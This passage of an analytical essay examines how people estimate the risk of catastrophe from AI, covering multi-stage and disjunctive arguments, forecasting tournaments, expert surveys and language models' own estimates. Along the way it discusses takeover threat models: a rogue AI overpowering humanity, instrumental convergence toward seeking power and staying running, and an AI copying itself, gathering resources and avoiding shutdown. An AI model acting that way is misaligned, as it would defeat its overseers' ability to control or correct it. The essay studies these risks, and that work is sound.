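The reviews also provide mixed evidence that people avoid extreme probabilities. David Thorstad assigned 0.1% to one stage and 0.5% to another, and Kokotajlo assigned at least 90% to each of four. But Kokotajlo was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and put the overall risk at 65% although his six figures multiply to 44%.

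### Survival as a narrow target

Soares gave the pessimists' alternative at greater length the following year, writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. People kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to thread a needle in order to reach catastrophe. He thought it would have to thread a needle to survive, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. In his simplified account, three broad things have to go right:

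- A leading organisation has a workable plan for using AI to prevent a catastrophe, and enough time to carry it out.
- Researchers solve alignment, noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it.
- The organisation that builds the AI can tell real solutions from fake ones, heed warnings and keep its technology from leaking.

Each has several conditions of its own.

Soares saw that he might be making the opposite mistake to the one he had warned about. He conceded that his conditions are correlated and that, for instance, very good technical work might make up for a badly run organisation. Survival is therefore more likely than the figure he would get by multiplying the separate chances. However many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He considers that chance small, partly because of how badly the American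 government handled COVID.

In the earlier example, suppose each of the three things has a 90% chance of going right in a careful world and a 10% chance in a careless one. If the two worlds are equally likely, humanity has a better than one in three chance of surviving. The chance of ruin exceeds 90% only if the chance of a careful world is below about 14%. To justify his number, Soares therefore needs his low opinion of human competence as well as a long list of things that must go right.

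COVID is evidence for that opinion, but there is also evidence against it. Carlsmith pointed out that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have mostly refrained from cloning humans.

Readers of Soares's essay also found routes to survival that he had left out, such as slower progress in AI or a frightening accident that prompts a huge safety effort. One complained that he hadn't listed the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

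Pessimists defend that assumption with another disjunctive argument. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages an AI could have, such as speed or mathematical ability, and says many of them would each be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. If five such advantages each had an independent 50% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 97%. But the chances are probably not independent, because some obstacles would affect every advantage. For example, an AI might need years of physical experiments however fast it thinks.

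*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to disaster can lead people to overestimate the risk. Someone who lists twenty independent routes and gives each a 5% chance will put the chance of at least one at 64%. If the true figure for each route is 1%, the correct total is 18%. People reluctant to write down very small numbers will therefore exaggerate the total when they list ways to fail, just as they understate it when they list stages.

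### The 2.6% estimate

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used the staged method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five ways humanity might escape doom and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
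| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| Even a superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chances of failure multiply to 2.6%. He thought even this was an insane risk and wanted the world to do much more about it.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an alignment researcher at MIRI accused him of all three mistakes that Yudkowsky had described. The most specific charge was double counting. Researchers would need better methods only if ordinary training had already failed, yet his reasons for expecting those methods to work included reinforcement learning and training in many environments, which are largely what would have just failed. The researcher suggested merging the two alignment stages into one. To give the same answer, that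 single stage would need a 91% chance of success, which sounds much bolder than two chances of 70%.

The researcher also listed routes to disaster that the five stages don't cover. One rogue AI might hold humanity hostage even if most others were safe, or people might gradually lose power to machines that outcompete them. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated the danger from people misusing AI at 8%, but the book's title would also be true if somebody used an AI to kill everyone. Adding the 8% would bring his total to roughly 10%.

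He had also defended his numbers by taking an "outside view" of each step, relying on general uncertainty about such questions. The researcher showed how this can go wrong in the other direction. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and a 99% chance of surviving any one year seems reasonable, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He agreed that if Trump passed the early stages, he would probably pass the rest. But he thought that even if people built misaligned agents and had no near miss, it was far from guaranteed that everyone would die. The researcher accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but replied that saying the figures are conditional doesn't ensure that they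 are.

The charge of double counting seems fair. If the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, the total doubles to 5.2%. If it also lowers the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 30%, the total is 9%. But no correction to the last three stages can take the total above 27%, his estimate of the chance that people build superintelligent agents and ordinary training fails to make them safe.

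Getting from there to near-certainty requires rejecting his 70% for ordinary training, which is a claim about AI, not about how to multiply. The researcher rejects it and argues that today's systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. He or she adds that a system trained by slaveholders on their own approval would have learned to defend slavery.

### The charge of overconfidence

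Alpert and Raiffa found that their participants gave ranges that were far too narrow, and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles", which means moving the upper and lower limits further apart. Yudkowsky repeated this advice in 2008. He is now nearly certain that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and Bentham's Bulldog and others think this is overconfident.

Some critics point to Yudkowsky's record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* offers evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. He himself withdrew one of his forecasts, a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025. But testing his calibration would require all his forecasts, not just a selection of bold ones. The essay's author later said that a second version should either drop its claim about how much people should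 defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

The MIRI researcher answered that the book claims everyone would die, not that its readers should be more than 90% sure of it, and that a non-expert who became that sure after reading one short book would be making a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares, the researcher said, had become confident after searching for solutions for years and finding none. The researcher also suggested that Bentham's Bulldog was arguably more confident than they were, because a 2.6% risk of doom means odds of about 37 to 1 against it, while being 95% sure of doom means odds of only 19 to 1 in favor. The arithmetic is right, but distance from 50% is a poor measure of overconfidence, since it would also make it overconfident to give a lottery ticket less than a 2.6% chance of winning.

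The pessimists' better answer is that survival is a narrow target, because humans would survive under only a few of the many aims an AI might have. This makes doom what Yudkowsky called an "antiprediction" in his debate with Hanson. On this view, near-certainty about doom follows from uncertainty about the AI, so it is consistent with the 2008 paper's advice.

The argument that most possible AIs would have bad aims supports a prediction of doom only if builders can't choose which aims an AI gets. Most ways of putting steel together don't make a bridge, but most bridges stand, because engineers choose the arrangement. Pessimists therefore need to be very sure of their theory that present methods can't steer an AI towards good aims. Suppose the chance of doom is 99% if that theory is right and 10% if it is wrong. Someone who is 80% sure of the theory should put doom at about 81%. To reach 95%,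 they would have to be about 96% sure of it. That is a lot of confidence in a theory about machines nobody has yet built, particularly for someone who has warned readers that people are often wrong when they feel sure.

By the same calculation, if Bentham's Bulldog gives the pessimists' theory even a 10% chance of being right, his estimate of doom can't be lower than about 10%, however safe AI would be otherwise. To keep his estimate at 2.6%, he has to be more than 97% sure that the theory is wrong.

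### Arithmetic that both sides should accept

The product rule is a theorem, and nothing in Yudkowsky's warning contradicts it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

It applies equally to a chain that leads to doom and to one that leads to survival. To get the total risk, one has to add the routes that the chain leaves out:

P(doom) = P(doom through the listed stages) + P(doom in any other way).

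The two sides can therefore disagree only about the conditional probabilities and the omitted routes. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about both, though mostly about the conditional probabilities. Carlsmith doubted that the omitted routes made up close to half the danger from power-seeking AI, while Soares thought they added something to his own estimate, which was already high.

Calling doom "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" doesn't help settle either question, because any list of things that doom requires is also a list of ways to survive. It would be more useful for each side to write out what doom requires and what survival requires, then check that its chances of the two add up to 100%. If they don't, the missing cases will show which requirements aren't necessary.

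Each side could also say in advance what it would believe after each stage. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, gives a 60% chance that people would shut down a dangerous AI after a near miss. If a serious near miss happens and companies carry on regardless, he should raise his estimate of doom considerably, and if governments instead respond with a ban that holds, Soares should lower his.

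## Evidence on whether people underestimate or overestimate AI risk

Some critics reverse Yudkowsky's charge and say that bias makes people too afraid of AI. Nobody knows how large the risk is, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They check whether people give the same answer when the wording of a question changes, how well people forecast events that have since happened, and whether those who know most about AI safety worry most. So far, this work shows that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but not whether they underestimate or overestimate the danger.

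### The charge that bias inflates fear

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski made a well-known version of the charge in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He imagines visitors in strange robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's conversation, their case seems airtight. Cegłowski says a listener can take the inside view and judge the case on its merits, or take the outside view, ignore the content, and conclude that the visitors belong to a cult because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

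Cegłowski thinks the arguments for an AI catastrophe fail on their merits. He also thinks that even people who find them convincing should hesitate because of how believers behave. He says believers expect a machine with godlike powers, feel they must act at once, ask for money, and admire one another for outlandish ideas. He adds that they multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future people, and that no experiment with existing technology could prove them wrong.

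He also distrusts his own judgment. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. This is a good reason for caution. Suppose he gives a strange theory a 1% chance of being true, and expects to find the case for it convincing 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Once convinced, he should raise his estimate only to

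0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%.

But an easily persuaded person should be just as wary of a convincing case against the theory.

Cegłowski does argue about AI itself before he discusses the believers, as Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter advised. He says that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have little hope of giving a self-improving machine reliable values. This argument seems to help his opponents, because pessimists would agree with it. The outside view has also changed since 2016, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in AI, now warn that AI could endanger civilisation. Anyone who dismissed the idea because of who believed it therefore has less reason to do so.

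Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, explains fear of catastrophe with some of the same biases that Yudkowsky used to explain calm. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he points out that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a stated probability of disaster only expresses somebody's confidence that it will happen. He thinks availability and negativity bias (giving bad things more weight than good ones) inflate these estimates, and notes that Hollywood has made more than 250 films about the end of the world. Commentators also have a motive to exaggerate, because they seem serious if they predict doom and naive if they stay calm.

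Yudkowsky thought people keep quiet about AI because they are afraid of looking foolish, whereas Pinker thinks sounding alarmed earns respect. Both could be right about different audiences. But Pinker's argument has a gap, because if a probability can't be checked against how often the event happens, nobody can show that it is too high.

Pinker's best evidence is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, but many countries and small businesses that made no repairs had no problems either. They serve as a control group, which most historical comparisons lack. But Y2K is a single false alarm, and Pinker accepts that other warnings may be true.

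Pinker puts extinction by AI in the same class as Y2K. He says people who fear that a machine will want to dominate them are confusing intelligence with a desire for power, which evolution happened to combine in humans. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) replied that Pinker's chapter on existential threats was full of bad scholarship. He complained that when the two met, he had explained the difference between an AI's final goals and its instrumental goals, which are means to something else, and that Pinker raised an objection minutes later that the explanation had already answered. Whatever an AI ultimately wants, it will usually be more likely to get it if it keeps running and controls more resources. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, and it would give a machine a reason to seek power even if it didn't value power for its own sake. Whether future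 systems will pursue goals in this way is a question about AI, and neither man can settle it by showing that the other is biased.

Pinker also warns that exaggerated fear does harm. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and people who worry about exotic dangers may give less attention to climate change. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess the related claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge of investment in AI, and thought it more likely that ChatGPT had caused both the talk and the investment. They also note that critics of the extinction argument have mostly made their case in the media, and few have set it out rigorously in academic work.

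### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. When the researchers showed the same people the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the experiment in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

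The new figure was 600,000 times lower. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss fell from 160 million lives to about 270.

Some people probably overstated their fear the first time. Someone who rarely uses numbers below 1% may say "2%" to mean "hardly any chance". Karger's example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

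But the low answers are no more trustworthy. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number remaining. An estimate of one in 30 million is also very hard to defend. Suppose someone thinks extinction would have only a 1% chance of happening if the pessimists' theory were correct. To arrive at one in 30 million, that person would have to give the theory itself less than one chance in 300,000.

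The experiment changed two things at once by showing people examples of rare events and asking them to answer in odds instead of percentages. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suspected that people asked for percentages tend to pick numbers between 1 and 99. Another proposed separating the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds. An employee of the institute guessed that experts and experienced forecasters would be harder to sway than the public, but as of 2024 the institute had not tested this.

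Examples of known risks can make people's estimates more accurate. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American has less than a one in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, and she changed her answer to one in 70,000. He believed the right answer was around one in 50,000. Researchers know the true figures for such deaths, so they can test which way of asking gives the most accurate answers. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment to do this. Researchers would still have to guess whether the best method for bee stings is also the best for extinction.

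Experts' forecasts are inconsistent too. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". It asked others the same question about every occupation, which it called "full automation of labor". An occupation is made up of tasks, so full automation should be possible at least as early as high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap between the two questions in 2023 was much larger than the 13 years by which the forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved during a year of rapid progress in AI. Perhaps people who hear "occupation" think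 of particular jobs, such as surgery, that seem especially hard to automate.

The 2022 survey found a similar problem with estimates of risk. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median was 10% among researchers who answered a narrower question, about the chance of this happening because people fail to control AI. Rating the narrower event as more likely looks like the conjunction fallacy, but it may be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions and many answers were close to the boundary between 5% and 10%.

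These results also make agreement between groups harder to interpret. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the American public's median estimate of extinction risk was close to the specialists'. This agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate if both groups were choosing a small, familiar percentage.

### The forecasting tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They made private forecasts, argued in teams, and then forecast again. The organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

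At the start, the median expert on AI gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger recalled an expert who relied on Toby Ord's book for a number, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so the disagreement may partly have been about how fragile the world is.

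By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
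| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. These results count as fewer than four separate mistakes, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, and anyone who underestimated how fast those models would improve was bound to be wrong several times. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives about a one in 32,000 chance of all four events, but that calculation assumes the events were independent.

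On questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate overall as the superforecasters. They had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts may have expected technology in general to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

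Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a reason for caution about superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, because a habit of predicting little change works well on most short-term questions but would fail to predict an extinction.

### Underestimating progress and underestimating danger

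Forecasters could be wrong about how fast AI would improve without being wrong about its danger. The catastrophe pessimists fear requires an AI that is both powerful and lethal. High scores in mathematics make powerful AI more likely, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such a system would kill people.

The Forecasting Research Institute later studied 22 people chosen for their disagreement about AI, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. But the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Nearly all the disagreement was about what would happen after such AI arrived, since being certain of its arrival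 would have raised the sceptics' estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12 / 0.9).

The speed of AI progress may still matter. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a collapse in population and human wellbeing, within the next 1,000 years. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. The sceptics therefore saw a serious danger, but mostly after 2100. If AI is arriving decades earlier than they expected, some of that danger may come earlier too.

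The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well. They also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring their views closer together. The answer to the best question would have narrowed the gap between them by only about one percentage point on average.

In the tournament, people who made more accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject badly, because forecasters wait decades to find out whether they were right and there are no good short-term outcomes to score instead. Karger adds that an exponential curve looks almost flat at first, so people with very different expectations for 2100 can make the same forecast for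 next year. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Whether calm comes from ignorance

Another way to look for bias is to check whether people who know more about AI safety are more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Many knew little about the arguments that AI is dangerous. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

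Those who knew the term were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

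Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But safety researchers alone could account for much of this pattern. About 25 people in the survey were familiar with scalable oversight. Suppose ten of them were the safety researchers, and none of those ten agreed about the off switch. If the other fifteen agreed as often as everybody else, about six would have agreed, or 25% of the group. The actual figure was 15%, or about four people. On these assumptions, the survey's result differs by only two people from what it would have been if learning about the subject had changed nobody's mind.

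Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field tried to change participants' opinions by having each of them read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short, ordinary news article. Their views barely changed. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

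The most concerned participants in the survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could also argue that they worry because they don't understand how real systems work, and the evidence for that would be about as good as Field's evidence for his suggestion.

### Who answers surveys about AI risk

Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from about one in ten. People with strong views about a subject are usually more willing to spend time on a survey about it. Suppose 10% of experts are very worried, and they are five times as likely to reply as the rest. They will then make up

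0.1 × 5 / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%

of the answers. Field also recruited safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety.

The forecasting tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people consider AI a leading threat. The tournament also lost 51% of its experts and 19% of its superforecasters before the end, so the 3% estimate comes from an unusual group of experts who were willing to debate global risks for months.

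*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, run with 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies did nothing new. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or skill at designing weapons.

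These numbers cover much milder events than the tournament's, though they sound far more alarming. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

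The panel was also limited to people willing to complete three rounds of questions about AI risk, many of whom co-authored the paper. People who think the subject is overblown were presumably less likely to take part. The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert who had no idea and spread it evenly would have given catastrophe 20%.

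These forecasts will be easy to check soon, unlike most forecasts of extinction. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Many of the risks overlap, so the panel's answers imply a lower figure, but five years without any such catastrophe would still be a sign that the experts had overestimated the risks.

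### Asking the machines

In November 2026, Kauk (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 were far more divided. Their median was 5%, their mean 16.2%, and the middle nine-tenths of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

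The language models' agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately. The models learn from much the same text, which includes published surveys of experts and may include this question with its answers. Companies also train them in similar ways to give acceptable replies. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters 18% of the time.

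A standard formula shows how little such agreement can be worth. If *n* judges make errors with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With 241 judges and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. With a correlation of 0.9, it is barely more than one. Nobody knows the correlation for language models on this question, but it is surely high.

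More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to ability, so more capable models may identify more of the danger, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and then asking it for an estimate, which would be a much better test of whether it can assess the risk independently.

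### Predictable updating

In his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", Carlsmith proposed a test that people can apply to their own opinions without knowing the true risk. He observed that people can accept the argument for danger in the abstract without feeling worried, yet expect to be frightened once they see a powerful AI at work. If they expect to be more worried later, they should be more worried now, because a present estimate should equal the average of the estimates a person expects to hold later. Yudkowsky's advice to young researchers rests on the same rule.

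Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that within ten years AI systems will do most scientific research without human help, and she knows that if she saw this happen, she would raise her estimate to 15%. If it didn't happen, she would lower it to 1%. Her estimate today should therefore be

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 1% = 9.4%.

Her 2% is inconsistent with her other numbers, so either she should be more worried now or one of those numbers is wrong. The rule also limits how much future alarm anyone can expect. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't consistently think there is more than a 2% chance of one day putting it at 50%, because that possibility alone would push the average of their possible future estimates above 1%.

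This kind of error could well be common, because people find it hard to take seriously something they haven't seen. Americans' concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT became popular, although researchers had been predicting better chatbots for years. But the argument applies only to future opinions that a person has reason to trust. If the forecaster expects a striking demonstration to frighten her more than the evidence justifies, she shouldn't adopt that fear in advance. She should also allow for the possibility that powerful systems will do research for years and behave well throughout, which might leave her less worried than she is today.

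The sceptics in the institute's study of 22 people seem to have passed this test. They said they would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, so this possibility added 0.01 percentage points to their estimate.

The Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 doesn't meet the sceptics' condition, but it could reasonably make them think the condition more likely. If they now gave it a 30% chance, their estimate should already have risen to

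0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.09% ≈ 0.36%,

without waiting for the evaluators. That is more than three times their old figure and still far below the other group's 20%.
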